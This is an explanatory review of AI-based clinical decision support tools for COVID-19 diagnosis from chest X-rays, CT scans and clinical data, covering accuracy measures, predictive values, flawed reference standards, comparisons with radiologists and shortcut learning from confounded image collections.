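# Clinical decision support systems for automated COVID-19 diagnosis: accuracy, clinician reliance and hospital safety

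## What the systems do and how accuracy is measured

A clinical decision support system (CDSS) is software that uses a patient's data to give a clinician an assessment or a recommendation. From early 2020, researchers and companies built many such systems to estimate whether a patient has COVID-19. Some analyse chest X-rays or computed tomography (CT) scans. Others use blood tests, symptoms or sound recordings, such as a cough. The output is usually a score or a label, which the clinician weighs against the other evidence before making a decision. Most of the studies date from 2020 to 2024 and tested the software of those years.

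### Why hospitals wanted them

The standard test for COVID-19 is RT-PCR (reverse transcription polymerase chain reaction), which copies and detects the virus's genetic material, usually from a nose or throat swab. In early 2020, laboratories could not run enough of these tests. In Wuhan, the city in China's Hubei province where the outbreak began, people with fever and cough queued for hours, and hospitals usually turned away those who tested negative, although doctors knew that the test missed infections. In mid-February, Hubei began to count patients whom doctors had diagnosed from CT scans without a positive test. These patients accounted for 13,332 of the 14,840 cases added on the first day (Fortune, 2020). A week later, the province again required a confirming test, which one bank economist thought was a sign that the shortage of kits had eased (Fortune, 2020).

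Hospitals in other countries improvised in similar ways. *Artificial intelligence in respiratory pandemics* (Straub, Estrada Lobato and colleagues, 2024) describes how doctors in northern Italy used CT to sort patients while waiting for RT-PCR results, and how Brazilian hospitals used X-rays because they were short of both tests and CT scanners.

Slow test results caused problems even in hospitals with their own laboratories. Brendish, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical impact of molecular point-of-care testing for suspected COVID-19 in hospital*, followed about a thousand patients who came to Southampton General Hospital in England between 20 March and 29 April 2020. Laboratory RT-PCR results took a median of 21.3 hours. Until then, staff kept suspected patients together in assessment areas, where uninfected patients could catch the virus from infected ones. Patients tested this way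 took a median of 28.8 hours from arrival to reach the right ward.

*Artificial Intelligence-based Clinical Decision Support for COVID-19* (Unberath, Ghobadi and colleagues, 2020) describes two errors a hospital can make when deciding which patients to isolate. If staff fail to isolate an infected patient quickly, the virus spreads to other patients and staff. If they isolate too many people, they use up protective equipment and delay care for other illnesses. Software that could sort patients within minutes of an X-ray or a blood count looked like a way to reduce both errors.

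But the need weakened as tests became faster. The Southampton researchers gave the other half of their patients a PCR test on a machine beside the admission area. It returned results in a median of 1.7 hours and detected 176 of 177 infections. The trial was not randomised, and the patients who got the bedside test were somewhat sicker, but neither fact can explain a difference of almost twenty hours. Rapid antigen tests, which detect viral proteins on a swab, then made testing quick and convenient outside the laboratory. *Updates in Management of SARS-CoV-2 Infection*, an editorial overview from 2022, calls this change a revolution in diagnostic procedures.

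The World Health Organization's *Use of chest imaging in COVID-19* (June 2020) suggested that doctors not use chest imaging to diagnose patients with symptoms when they could get timely RT-PCR results. It suggested imaging when RT-PCR was unavailable, results were delayed, or a first test was negative but the doctor still strongly suspected COVID-19. WHO rated the evidence for this advice as low in certainty. Still, the same limit reasonably applies to image-based tools, since software that reads a scan can add little to the diagnosis when doctors have no diagnostic reason to order the scan.

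### Rule-based and learned systems

*An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces computer-based systems to the 1970s and divides them into two types. In a rule-based system, often called "knowledge-based", experts write medical knowledge as IF-THEN statements. A simple rule for COVID-19 might be: IF the patient has a fever AND has lost the sense of smell AND has met a confirmed case, THEN advise isolation and a test. The program checks which rules apply to the patient's data and presents the result. A clinician can read the rules to see why the system gave its advice, but somebody has to keep the rules up to date, which is hard with a disease whose known symptoms change from month to month.

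Developers build a learned system from past patients' data and the correct diagnosis for each patient, without writing the rules themselves. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those diagnoses as closely as possible. For images, developers usually use a convolutional neural network, which passes many small filters over the picture and learns from the examples which patterns of light and dark are associated with the disease. Such a model can pick up patterns that no expert has described, but its reasoning is hard to inspect, which Sutton and colleagues list among the main problems of learned systems. Both kinds of system give their output to a clinician, and *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a January 2026 review of diagnostic errors, still defines a CDSS as an aid and not a replacement.

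Most of the systems studied for COVID-19 diagnosis are learned systems. Ameri, Ameri and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical decision support systems (CDSS) in assistance to COVID-19 diagnosis*, searched four databases up to September 2023 and found 68 studies that met their criteria, of which 52 described learned systems and 16 rule-based ones. Convolutional networks appeared in 33 studies, and 43 used chest X-rays or CT scans. The reviewers suggest that chest images were popular because collections of them were publicly available.

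The count of 68 understates the size of the field, because Ameri and colleagues left out papers that presented a diagnostic algorithm without a role in decision support. Born, Beymer and colleagues (2021), in *On the role of artificial intelligence in medical imaging of COVID-19*, counted 463 papers on artificial intelligence and COVID-19 imaging from 2020, 72% of them about diagnosis.

The two reviews also differ in how they treat study quality. Ameri and colleagues wrote a scoping review, which maps existing research, and did not assess the quality of the studies. They report that the convolutional networks reached accuracies between 75% and 99.62%, and that most studies found a positive effect on diagnosis. Because they did not judge how each study chose and tested its patients, these findings only summarise what developers reported. Born and colleagues graded the papers by their maturity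 for clinical use, placing almost 70% in the lowest grade and only 12 papers in the highest. Papers on diagnosis scored worse than papers on severity or prognosis.

### Scores, thresholds and measures

Researchers measure a tool's accuracy by comparing its results with a reference standard, which is the test or judgement that a study treats as the correct diagnosis. In most COVID-19 studies, it is RT-PCR. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease, by this standard, whom the tool classifies as positive. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it classifies as negative.

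Most learned systems produce a score rather than a yes or no. CAD4COVID-XRay, for example, a Dutch program from April 2020, takes one frontal chest X-ray and returns a number from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of COVID-19. Someone must choose a threshold, and the tool flags patients who score at or above it. Lowering the threshold catches more infected patients, which raises sensitivity, but also causes more false alarms, which lowers specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off across all possible thresholds, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number. The AUC is the probability that the tool scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

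A hospital, however, has to pick a single threshold. In *COVID-19 screening in low resource settings using artificial intelligence for chest radiographs*, Murphy, Muhairwe and colleagues (2023) tested a related program on patients in Lesotho and South Africa, using white blood cell counts and a marker of inflammation from a finger prick. The AUC was 0.74, and at the threshold the researchers suggested, the program had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 63%. A rapid antigen test in the same study had a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 98%. The program missed fewer infections than the antigen test but flagged more than a third of the uninfected patients. Which is better depends on what happens to flagged patients next, since a second test is a much smaller burden than a bed on a COVID-19 ward.

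The table shows how many of the 52 studies of learned systems reported each common measure, according to Ameri and colleagues.

| Measure | What it gives | Studies reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all patients whom the tool classifies correctly | 43 |
| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags | 35 |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision | 26 |
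| Precision (positive predictive value) | Share of flagged patients who have the disease | 20 |
| Specificity | Share of patients without the disease whom the tool clears | 20 |
| AUC | Ranking of patients with the disease above those without it, over all thresholds | 12 |

Accuracy, the most popular measure, is among the least useful to a hospital because it combines missed cases and false alarms and depends heavily on how many of the patients are ill. If 3 patients in 100 have COVID-19, a program that labels everyone negative is 97% accurate but misses all three. Sensitivity alone is also misleading, because a program that labels everyone positive scores 100%. Readers need both sensitivity and specificity at a stated threshold, but fewer than half of the 52 studies reported specificity.

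### What a positive result is worth

Sensitivity and specificity start from patients whose diagnosis is known. The doctor at the bedside starts from the tool's result and wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the predictive value. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, and the negative predictive value the share of negative results that are correct. Both depend on prevalence, meaning how common the disease is among the people tested:

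positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

*Artificial intelligence for imaging-based COVID-19 detection*, a systematic review, lists a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 92% for the X-ray program DeepCOVID-XR. Suppose a hospital uses a tool with those figures on 1,000 patients with suspected COVID-19, of whom 30% are infected. That prevalence is realistic for a first wave, since 28% of one group and 39.5% of the other tested positive in the Southampton study. The tool correctly flags 213 of the 300 infected patients (71%) and misses the other 87. It also wrongly flags 56 of the 700 uninfected patients (8%). Of the 269 alarms, 213 are correct, or 79%.

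If the same tool examines 1,000 patients when only 3% are infected, most of its alarms are false.

| Per 1,000 patients | 30% infected | 3% infected |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 213 | 21 |
| False alarms | 56 | 78 |
| Missed cases | 87 | 9 |
| Correctly cleared | 644 | 892 |
| Positive predictive value | 79% | about 21% |
| Negative predictive value | 88% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 86% | 91% |

The software is the same in both columns, but in the second its accuracy is higher and four out of five alarms are wrong. The original specificity estimate for DeepCOVID-XR is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 87% to 96%, and at 3% prevalence that range alone moves the positive predictive value from about 14% to about 35%.

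At 30% prevalence, the negative predictive value is 88%, so about one in eight of the patients whom the tool clears is infected. If staff put four cleared patients, chosen at random, in a shared bay, the chance that at least one carries the virus is about 40%. At 3% prevalence, it is about 4%. A negative result is therefore least reliable in the middle of a wave, when beds are short and staff are most tempted to act on it. A false positive also does harm if staff move the patient straight to a COVID-19 ward, because this exposes an uninfected patient to infected ones. A hospital can avoid much of both risks by using the tool only to decide whom to isolate first and waiting for RT-PCR results before moving anyone into a shared bay.

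The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed while prevalence changes. In practice they shift too, because how ill hospital patients are and what other diseases they have differ between quiet months and surges.

### When the reference standard is wrong

All of these figures assume that the reference standard is correct, but RT-PCR is an imperfect standard. False positives are rare, while false negatives are more common and estimates of their frequency vary widely. *False-negative results of initial RT-PCR assays for COVID-19* (Arevalo-Rodriguez, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues, 2020) pooled 34 studies with 12,057 confirmed cases and concluded that in a comparable new setting the first test might miss between 2% and 54% of infected patients. It rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. It also counted only patients who later tested positive by RT-PCR, so its figures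 exclude infected people whom the test missed every time.

Part of the variation comes from timing. From the results of 60 people with symptoms, *Insight into the practical performance of RT-PCR testing for SARS-CoV-2* estimates that RT-PCR misses 34% of infections on the day symptoms start and 11% four days later. Wikramaratna, Paton and colleagues (2020) found in *Estimating the false-negative test probability of SARS-CoV-2 by RT-PCR* that the virus becomes harder to detect again later in the illness, and that throat swabs are less likely to detect it than swabs from the back of the nose. The laboratory's method also matters. In Southampton, laboratory RT-PCR found 15 of 24 infections in the first week of the study, and 137 of 153 after the laboratory improved the test and added a second viral gene as a target. *Complementary Roles of RT-PCR and Next-Generation Sequencing in Post-Vaccination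 SARS-CoV-2 Infection*, published in September 2026, still describes RT-PCR as the reference method in most clinical settings, but warns that a negative result cannot always exclude infection.

Errors in RT-PCR can raise or lower a tool's measured accuracy. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 1,000 patients with 300 infected, RT-PCR detects 86% of infections, close to the overall Southampton figure, and gives no false positives. It labels 258 patients as infected and wrongly labels 42 as healthy. If the tool's errors are independent of the test's errors, it flags 71% of each group. Its measured sensitivity is still 71%, but its 30 correct alarms among the 42 are counted as false. The tool therefore looks worse than it is, with measured specificity falling from 92% to 88% and measured positive predictive value from 79% to 68%. Something similar happens when a patient comes to hospital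 late, with pneumonia clear on the scan but little virus left in the throat.

The tool and the test could instead miss the same people, for example those in the first days of infection, with little virus on the swab and clear lungs on the X-ray. In the extreme case, the tool flags none of the 42 infected patients the test missed. All 213 of its true alarms are then among the 258 patients who tested positive. Its measured sensitivity is 83%, but its real sensitivity is 71%, because the measurement leaves out the 42 missed patients. Comparing a tool with one swab per patient does not reveal which of the two distortions is present, or how large each is.

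Researchers can reduce the problem with repeated swabs or with a composite reference standard, which combines several tests. Brendish and colleagues counted a patient as infected only if a second PCR method confirmed the first, and sent conflicting samples to another laboratory whose staff did not know the earlier results. A composite that includes the CT scan can inflate a tool's measured accuracy if the tool reads the same scan, because agreeing with the radiologist counts as correct whether or not the patient has the virus. The Hubei patients whom doctors diagnosed from scans alone would make poor training examples for the same reason.

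### Which patients the developers tested

The same accuracy figure can be much stronger or weaker evidence depending on where the test patients came from. In internal validation, developers set aside some patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data and test the model on them. This can expose a model that has only memorised its examples, but it cannot reveal whether the model relies on a shortcut, a feature that goes with the diagnosis in the training data but is not a sign of the disease, such as a hospital's marker on the X-ray. External validation tests the model on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. In prospective validation, researchers fix the model and its threshold, then apply it to new patients as they arrive, including those with blurred images or missing blood results, whom a retrospective study may leave out.

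Many early developers did none of the harder tests. Unberath and colleagues noted in 2020 that recent papers often relied on whatever data were easiest to get, such as public image collections, without considering which patients a hospital would use the tool for. They argued that such studies can confirm that a technique works but cannot justify using it in a hospital. CAD4COVID-XRay illustrates the problem, although its developers were more careful than most. It had performed about as well as six radiologists at a second Dutch hospital, but on the patients in Lesotho and South Africa, Murphy and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.60, not far above chance. Most of the infected people there had mild symptoms, and a radiologist judged 100 of 153 readable X-rays from RT-PCR-positive patients to be entirely normal. Changing the threshold cannot solve this problem, because RT-PCR detects the infection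 itself, while an X-ray can show only its effects on the lungs.

### From the tool's result to the clinician's decision

A CDSS affects patients only through what a clinician does with its output, so this section distinguishes trust, reliance and automation bias. Trust is how dependable a clinician says or believes a tool is. Reliance is how far the clinician's decision follows the tool's advice. Researchers can observe reliance directly, for instance by comparing decisions made with and without the advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, including when it is wrong.

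Before the pandemic, Sutton and colleagues listed excessive trust in a system's accuracy among the possible harms of decision support. In the example with 30% prevalence, the danger lies mostly with the 731 patients whom the tool clears, because 87 of them are infected. A doctor who takes the result as settled will send these infected patients to an ordinary ward instead of ordering another swab, which could identify some of them.

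## Diagnosis from chest X-rays and CT scans

The tool in that example misses 29% of infected patients, and better software would still miss some of them. Many people with COVID-19 have normal-looking lungs, especially in the first days of illness, and a program that analyses only a chest image cannot detect the infection in these patients. Its measured accuracy therefore depends heavily on which patients the researchers include.

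### What COVID-19 looks like in the lungs

COVID-19 pneumonia partly fills the lungs' small air sacs with fluid and inflamed tissue. On a CT scan the affected areas appear as hazy grey patches, which radiologists call ground-glass opacities. According to *COVID-19 in early 2021*, most patients have several of these patches, in both lungs, and severe cases can also show consolidation, where the air sacs have filled completely and look solid white. X-rays show the same changes less clearly, because they flatten the whole chest into one picture, where the ribs or heart can hide a faint patch. Other viral pneumonias can look much the same.

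An infected patient can have a normal image because the virus has stayed in the nose and throat, has not yet damaged the lungs, or has damaged them too slightly to see. Murphy, Smits and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 on Chest Radiographs*, cite a study in which 69% of patients who needed hospital care had an abnormal X-ray at admission. The share rose to 80% during their stay, and the changes were most extensive 10 to 12 days after symptoms began. Up to 56% of people with symptoms can have normal chest images, according to Wehbe, Sheng and colleagues (2020), in *DeepCOVID-XR*. CT scans reveal more. In one large analysis, up to 97% of inpatients had abnormal scans, but inpatients are sicker than most people a hospital must triage on arrival.

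These shares roughly limit the sensitivity of an X-ray program. If 69% of infected patients have visible changes, a program that relies on those changes cannot have a sensitivity much above 69% unless it also flags normal images, which would raise more false alarms.

### How well people read the same images

The accuracy of clinicians reading scans unaided is a useful benchmark for any image tool. Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, kept an updated review of chest imaging in people with suspected COVID-19. *Cochrane 'living' systematic review on diagnostic accuracy of imaging for COVID-19* (Islam, 2022), a thesis by one of the review's lead authors, gives the pooled estimates from studies up to February 2021.

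| Imaging read by people | Studies | Participants | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 69 | 28,285 | 86.9% (83.6–89.6) | 78.3% (73.7–82.3) |
| X-ray | 17 | 8,530 | 73.1% (64.1–80.5) | 73.3% (61.9–82.2) |
| Lung ultrasound | 15 | 2,410 | 88.9% (84.9–92.0) | 72.2% (58.8–82.5) |

The X-ray estimate is the least settled. In the previous version of the review, with nine studies, its sensitivity was 80.6%.

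Islam concludes that CT and ultrasound may help to rule out COVID-19 but cannot distinguish it from other illnesses. Wehbe and colleagues consider imaging unsuitable even for ruling it out. At 30% prevalence, the pooled figures imply that about one in 15 patients with a negative CT reading is infected, and about one in seven with a negative X-ray reading. A hospital might accept the CT figure when choosing whom to test first, but is unlikely to when deciding who can share a room. A program that only matches this accuracy could save time or help where no radiologist is available, but it would not make the diagnosis more accurate.

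### From image to score

The programs in the main studies follow roughly the same steps, starting with preparing the image. Brightness and contrast vary between X-ray machines, so the software adjusts them to a common scale. It then often finds the outline of the lungs, crops away much of the rest and shrinks the picture. DeepCOVID-XR, built by researchers at Northwestern University in Illinois, makes four versions of each X-ray, cropped and uncropped, at 224 × 224 and 331 × 331 pixels. A CT scan needs an extra step because it is a stack of slices. *Artificial intelligence for rapid identification of the coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (Mei, Lee and colleagues, 2020) used a network trained on tuberculosis scans to pick out the most informative slices. This saves computing time, but the program can miss a small patch of pneumonia in a slice it leaves out.

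The prepared image then goes into a convolutional network, whose filters are small grids of numbers. The program slides each filter across the image, multiplies its numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products, which gives a map of where a certain pattern occurs. Filters in the first layers typically pick out edges. Later layers combine these maps into textures and shapes, and the last layer turns the result into a score between 0 and 1.

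Such a network has millions of adjustable numbers, far too many to set from a few hundred COVID-19 images. Developers therefore retrain a network that others have already trained on a different task, a method called transfer learning. CAD4COVID-XRay began as a commercial tuberculosis detector. Its developers retrained it on 22,184 X-rays from before the pandemic, some with pneumonia, and then on 994 images chosen to teach it to detect COVID-19, 512 of them from infected patients. The 24 networks in DeepCOVID-XR were first trained on more than 100,000 ordinary chest X-rays.

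In the final round of training, each image is labelled "infected" or "not infected", and the algorithm compares the network's score with that label. A common penalty is −log(p) for an infected patient and −log(1 − p) for an uninfected one, where p is the score. An infected patient who scores 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total penalty, and one who scores 0.1 adds 2.3. The algorithm changes the filters slightly to reduce the penalty and repeats this many thousands of times. It cannot detect wrong labels. Wehbe and colleagues labelled every X-ray from a hospital visit as positive if the patient tested positive at any point during the visit, so some of their "infected" images probably showed clear lungs.

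DeepCOVID-XR takes a weighted average of its 24 scores and flags the patient if the result is above 0.5. A score of this kind is not necessarily the probability that the patient is infected. In a 2022 test of BlueDocAI, a commercial X-ray program, the median score of patients who had tested negative was 54%.

Many programs also produce a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image. A common technique, Grad-CAM, estimates how strongly each region affected the score. Wehbe and colleagues found that the heatmaps for correctly flagged patients highlighted abnormal areas of the lungs, and took this as a check that the program was using relevant features. This check is weak because a heatmap shows which areas were important but not how the network used them.

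### X-ray programs against radiologists

Murphy and colleagues tested CAD4COVID-XRay on patients who came to the emergency department of the Jeroen Bosch Hospital in the Netherlands with respiratory symptoms in March and early April 2020. The hospital had supplied none of the training images. After excluding incomplete and unreadable X-rays, the researchers had 454 patients, 223 of whom had tested positive by RT-PCR. The system's AUC was 0.81, and its specificity was 78% at 75% sensitivity and 61% at 85% sensitivity.

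Six readers with between 5 and more than 30 years of experience graded the same X-rays as normal, abnormal without pneumonia, pneumonia unlikely to be COVID-19, or pneumonia consistent with COVID-19. The researchers compared the program with each reader at three cut-offs. At the loosest, which counted any abnormality as COVID-19, the program was significantly better than all six. At the strictest, which counted only pneumonia consistent with COVID-19, it was better than one reader, worse than another and not significantly different from the other four. The strictest cut-off gives the fairer comparison, because no radiologist would diagnose COVID-19 from just any abnormality, and it supports the paper's conclusion that the program and the readers performed comparably. Thirona, the company that developed the software, employed three of the paper's authors, although the others controlled the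 data.

DeepCOVID-XR learned from far more COVID-19 images. Wehbe and colleagues trained and tuned it on 14,788 X-rays from Northwestern's hospitals and clinics, and set aside the X-rays from one community hospital for testing. Its AUC on all 2,214 of those test X-rays was 0.90. Five radiologists then read 300 of them, one per patient. On this sample, the program's AUC was 0.88 and the radiologists' combined reading had an AUC of 0.85, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.13). The radiologists together had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%, close to the program's 71% and 92%. The program took about 18 minutes to read the 300 images, while each radiologist took at least two and a half hours.

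Northwestern University's press release *A.I. detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays with accuracy and speed* (2020) said that the program had "outperformed" the specialists by 1 to 6%. That range comes from comparing the program's accuracy of 82% with the five specialists' individual results, which ran from 76% to 81%. The paper claims only that they performed similarly, and 300 images are too few to support a stronger claim.

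How well the program detects COVID-19 before a patient tests positive matters more to a hospital than how it compares with radiologists. Of the 1,192 positive X-rays in the paper's full test set, staff had taken 263 before the patient's first positive RT-PCR result, when an early warning would have been most useful. The program flagged 156 of these, or 59%, compared with 80% of the others, probably because pneumonia becomes easier to see as the illness advances. A sensitivity that includes X-rays taken after the diagnosis therefore overstates how well the program would work for patients arriving at the hospital.

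Both teams also withheld clinical information from the radiologists. This makes the comparison fair to the software, but in ordinary work a radiologist may know about the patient's symptoms, such as a week of fever.

### CT with clinical information

Mei and colleagues gave their program some of that information. They collected first CT scans from 905 patients with suspected COVID-19 at 18 Chinese medical centres between January and March 2020. The 419 infected patients had positive RT-PCR results, and the researchers counted patients as uninfected only after at least two further negative tests. One network analysed the scan. A second used the patient's age, sex, symptoms, white blood cell counts and history of travel and exposure, and a third model combined the two. They tested the models on 279 of the patients, chosen at random.

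The CT network alone had an AUC of 0.86, the clinical network 0.80 and the combined model 0.92. Given the same clinical information as the software, a radiologist with ten years of experience reached 0.84 and a radiologist in specialist training 0.73.

The gap between the combined model's AUC of 0.92 and the senior radiologist's 0.84 is partly a product of the method. When a reader answers only yes or no, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The radiologist's sensitivity of 74.6% and specificity of 93.8% average 84.2%, which matches the reported AUC. At the model's chosen threshold, its 84.3% and 82.8% average 83.6%. By this measure the two were about equally good, but they made different errors. The model missed 21 infected patients and raised 25 false alarms, while the radiologist missed 34 and raised 9. Many hospitals would prefer the model's balance during an outbreak,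 but a radiologist asked to err on the side of caution might also have missed fewer patients and raised more false alarms.

The clearest gain was among the 25 infected patients whose scans both radiologists considered normal, about a fifth of the infected patients in the test set. The radiologists called all 25 negative, even though they had the clinical information. The combined model caught 17 and the clinical network alone caught 16, so most of the benefit did not require a scan. Exposure history was probably a strong clue in China in early 2020, but it would have become much weaker once the virus was spreading everywhere. The results also may not hold at other hospitals, because the random split drew test and training patients from the same 18 centres, and programs often lose accuracy at new sites.

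### A much lower result

Baruah, Runge and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest Radiograph Using Artificial Intelligence*, tested the program BlueDocAI at the Medical University of South Carolina. They chose 60 patients with positive RT-PCR results and 60 with negative results from April to October 2020. All had symptoms and an X-ray within two days of the test. The program's AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.67 for three radiologists.

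The paper concludes that the software was "not inferior" to the radiologists. But with 120 patients, the 95% interval for the program's AUC ran from 0.59 to 0.78, and the researchers tested only whether the two results differed, which cannot establish that they were equivalent. More importantly, both performed poorly. The program caught about 65% of the infected patients and wrongly flagged 35% of the others. Since experienced radiologists did no better, the images probably held too little information, although the paper does not report how many of them looked normal. Another program performed similarly, with an AUC of 0.70 in live use at 12 Minnesota hospitals, according to Applied Radiology's *AI Diagnostic Tool Underperforms in Detecting COVID-19 on Chest Radiographs*.

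The table compares these results, all of which use RT-PCR as the reference standard. Some of the accuracy figures were calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity.

| Program | Test patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD4COVID-XRay | 454, Netherlands | 75% | 78% | 77% | 0.81 |
| DeepCOVID-XR | 300, United States | 71% | 92% | 82% | 0.88 |
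| BlueDocAI | 120, United States | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.68 |
| Mei and colleagues, CT only | 279, China | 84% | 76% | 80% | 0.86 |
| Mei and colleagues, CT with clinical data | 279, China | 84% | 83% | 84% | 0.92 |

Judged by the Cochrane estimates, only DeepCOVID-XR is clearly better than the average human reading of an X-ray, and only in specificity. The CT network alone does no better than people reading CT scans. These comparisons are rough because patients differed between studies.

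### Why other studies reported up to 99%

The accuracies in the table range from 65% to 84%, while those that Ameri and colleagues collected for convolutional networks range from 75% to 99.62%. *Harnessing of Artificial Intelligence for the Diagnosis and Prevention of Hospital-Acquired Infections* describes an early example of the higher claims, a pre-trained network that reached 96.78% accuracy and 98.66% sensitivity on a collection of X-rays. If nearly a third of COVID-19 patients who need hospital care have a normal X-ray at admission, a sensitivity of almost 99% is implausible for patients arriving at a hospital. Either the collection included few infected people with normal X-rays, or the network was detecting something other than pneumonia.

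Case mix, meaning how ill the patients are and what else they have, can greatly change a program's measured accuracy. Suppose a program flags 90% of infected patients with visible pneumonia and 10% of those without it. Its sensitivity is 90% if every infected patient in the test has visible pneumonia, 65% if 69% do, and 34% if 30% do. The 30% is realistic. When Murphy and colleagues tested CAD4COVID-XRay in Lesotho and South Africa, a radiologist saw pneumonia in that share of infected people with readable X-rays. New equipment and new hospitals could explain some of the program's poor result there, but the radiologist did no better, flagging at most 30% of the infected and 27% of the uninfected, which is close to guessing.

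Some studies excluded patients who were difficult to diagnose. *Artificial intelligence for imaging-based COVID-19 detection*, a 2021 systematic review by Kriza and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists each study's criteria for including patients. Two CT studies left out COVID-19 patients whose scans showed no abnormality, and in one of these the program had 95% sensitivity and 96% specificity. Such studies measure how well software can tell one kind of pneumonia from another, which is useful, but emergency doctors also have to find infected patients with clear lungs.

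The choice of controls, the patients without COVID-19, matters just as much. In *Detection and characterization of COVID-19 findings in chest CT*, Gashi, Kubik-Huch and colleagues (2021) compared scans of RT-PCR-positive patients at a Swiss hospital with scans of people without symptoms who were about to have emergency surgery. For the final prediction, they kept only the 63 of 108 infected patients' scans that human readers had rated most suspicious and the 63 of 88 surgical patients' scans that readers had rated normal. The accuracy was 94% and the AUC was 0.95. They selected scans this way to exclude errors in the RT-PCR results, but this also excluded every doubtful case, for which a doctor would want help.

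Controls can also differ from the infected patients in ways unrelated to the virus. In one of the CT studies that Kriza and colleagues reviewed, the COVID-19 patients were 46 years old on average and the controls 62, so a network could have scored well partly by recognising older lungs. *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Chest X-ray for Differential Diagnosis of COVID-19 Pneumonia*, an Italian study, took its pneumonia controls from early 2019. This guarantees that no control had COVID-19, but any change in equipment or practice between then and the pandemic also separates the groups.

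The choice of reference standard alone changed DeepCOVID-XR's measured accuracy. On the same 300 images, its AUC was 0.88 against RT-PCR and 0.95 against the radiologists' combined reading. The second figure is higher because infections that both the program and the radiologists missed do not count as errors. A CT triage program in *Role of Imaging in the Management of Patients with SARS-CoV-2 Lung Involvement* also had an AUC of 0.95, with radiologists' reports as the reference standard, so this figure measures how well the program reproduced those reports. The program took about half a minute, compared with 16 minutes for the radiologists.

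No study separates all three influences, so the exact share of the variation in results due to each is unknown. Case mix probably has the largest effect, because CAD4COVID-XRay's AUC was 0.21 lower in Lesotho and South Africa, where most infected patients had mild illness, while changing the reference standard changed the AUC by 0.07.

### What the comparison studies add up to

Kriza and colleagues looked for studies that compared software with human readers on COVID-19 images. They found 20 and excluded eight because of a high risk of bias in at least two areas. Of the remaining 12, seven used CT and five used X-rays. The original researchers concluded that the software performed about as well as the readers in six studies and better in two X-ray studies. Three CT studies reported that readers improved with the software's help, and one concerned changes in the lungs between two scans.

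On the studies' test sets, median sensitivity was 85% for the software and 71% for the human readers. Median specificity was similar, at 86.5% for the software and 85% for the readers. The reviewers also found that results varied less between programs than between people. These figures should be interpreted cautiously because the review counted each combination of reader and cut-off separately. The lowest human specificity in the review, 26%, matches that of a reader in the CAD4COVID-XRay study at the cut-off that treated any abnormality as COVID-19. Part of the apparent inconsistency between readers therefore comes from differences in the cut-offs used.

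Even the 12 better studies had serious weaknesses. Only three used RT-PCR alone as the reference standard, and four did not describe their standard clearly enough. Only three reported external validation results, and accuracy was lower in external validation where the reviewers could make a direct comparison. Test sets ranged from 18 to 2,193 patients. Several papers left out confidence intervals or described their patients poorly, and infected and uninfected groups often differed in age and sex. The reviewers found the studies too dissimilar to pool into one estimate and warned against firmly concluding that the software was more accurate.

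They thought the software was most promising where COVID-19 was common, flagging suspected cases for urgent attention with a human reader still involved. They doubted that imaging would perform well enough for patients with early, mild or symptomless infection.

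## Why accuracy fell in new hospitals

Part of the gap between the accuracy developers published and the accuracy a new hospital could expect arose because some infected patients had normal lungs. But some programs also lost accuracy on patients whose pneumonia a radiologist could see. Developers had often trained these programs on images in which the diagnosis correlated with where the image came from, so a network could score well by recognising the place.

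### When the source gives away the diagnosis

Labelled COVID-19 X-rays were scarce in early 2020, so researchers combined public collections, often taking all the infected patients' images from one and all the uninfected patients' images from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) calls this close to the worst possible case of confounding, where something other than the disease separates the two groups. Any consistent difference between the collections, such as the lettering on the images, then matches the diagnosis perfectly.

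Suppose all the infected patients' X-rays come from hospital A, where staff mark the patient's left side with a large L, and all the others come from hospital B, where the L is small. A network that responds only to the size of the letter classifies every image correctly, including any test images the developers set aside from these two hospitals. At hospital C, where every L is small, it labels every patient uninfected, so its sensitivity is zero and its AUC is 0.5. Training can produce such a network because it only reduces the penalty for wrong scores, and nothing in it specifies which parts of the image are medically relevant.

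Source confounding may have inflated some early results. Laino, Ammirabile and colleagues (2021), in *The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients*, list X-ray programs with sensitivities of 97.9% to 100% and specificities of 95% to 98.8%. They also describe a CT study by Harmon and colleagues, which they value for its mix of countries. Its 922 infected patients came from China, Italy and Japan, while the controls came from two American institutions or a public collection. The program had an AUC of 0.95, but some of that may have come from differences between countries in scanners or patients. DeGrave and colleagues cite the same study as an example of source confounding in CT. Adding more countries does not solve the problem if each one supplies mainly infected patients or mainly controls.

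### Copied images and children's lungs

*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed papers on COVID-19 imaging that appeared between January and early October 2020. The final version covers 62 papers, about half of which used public image collections. Anyone could upload images to many of these collections, and nobody guaranteed that the patients had COVID-19.

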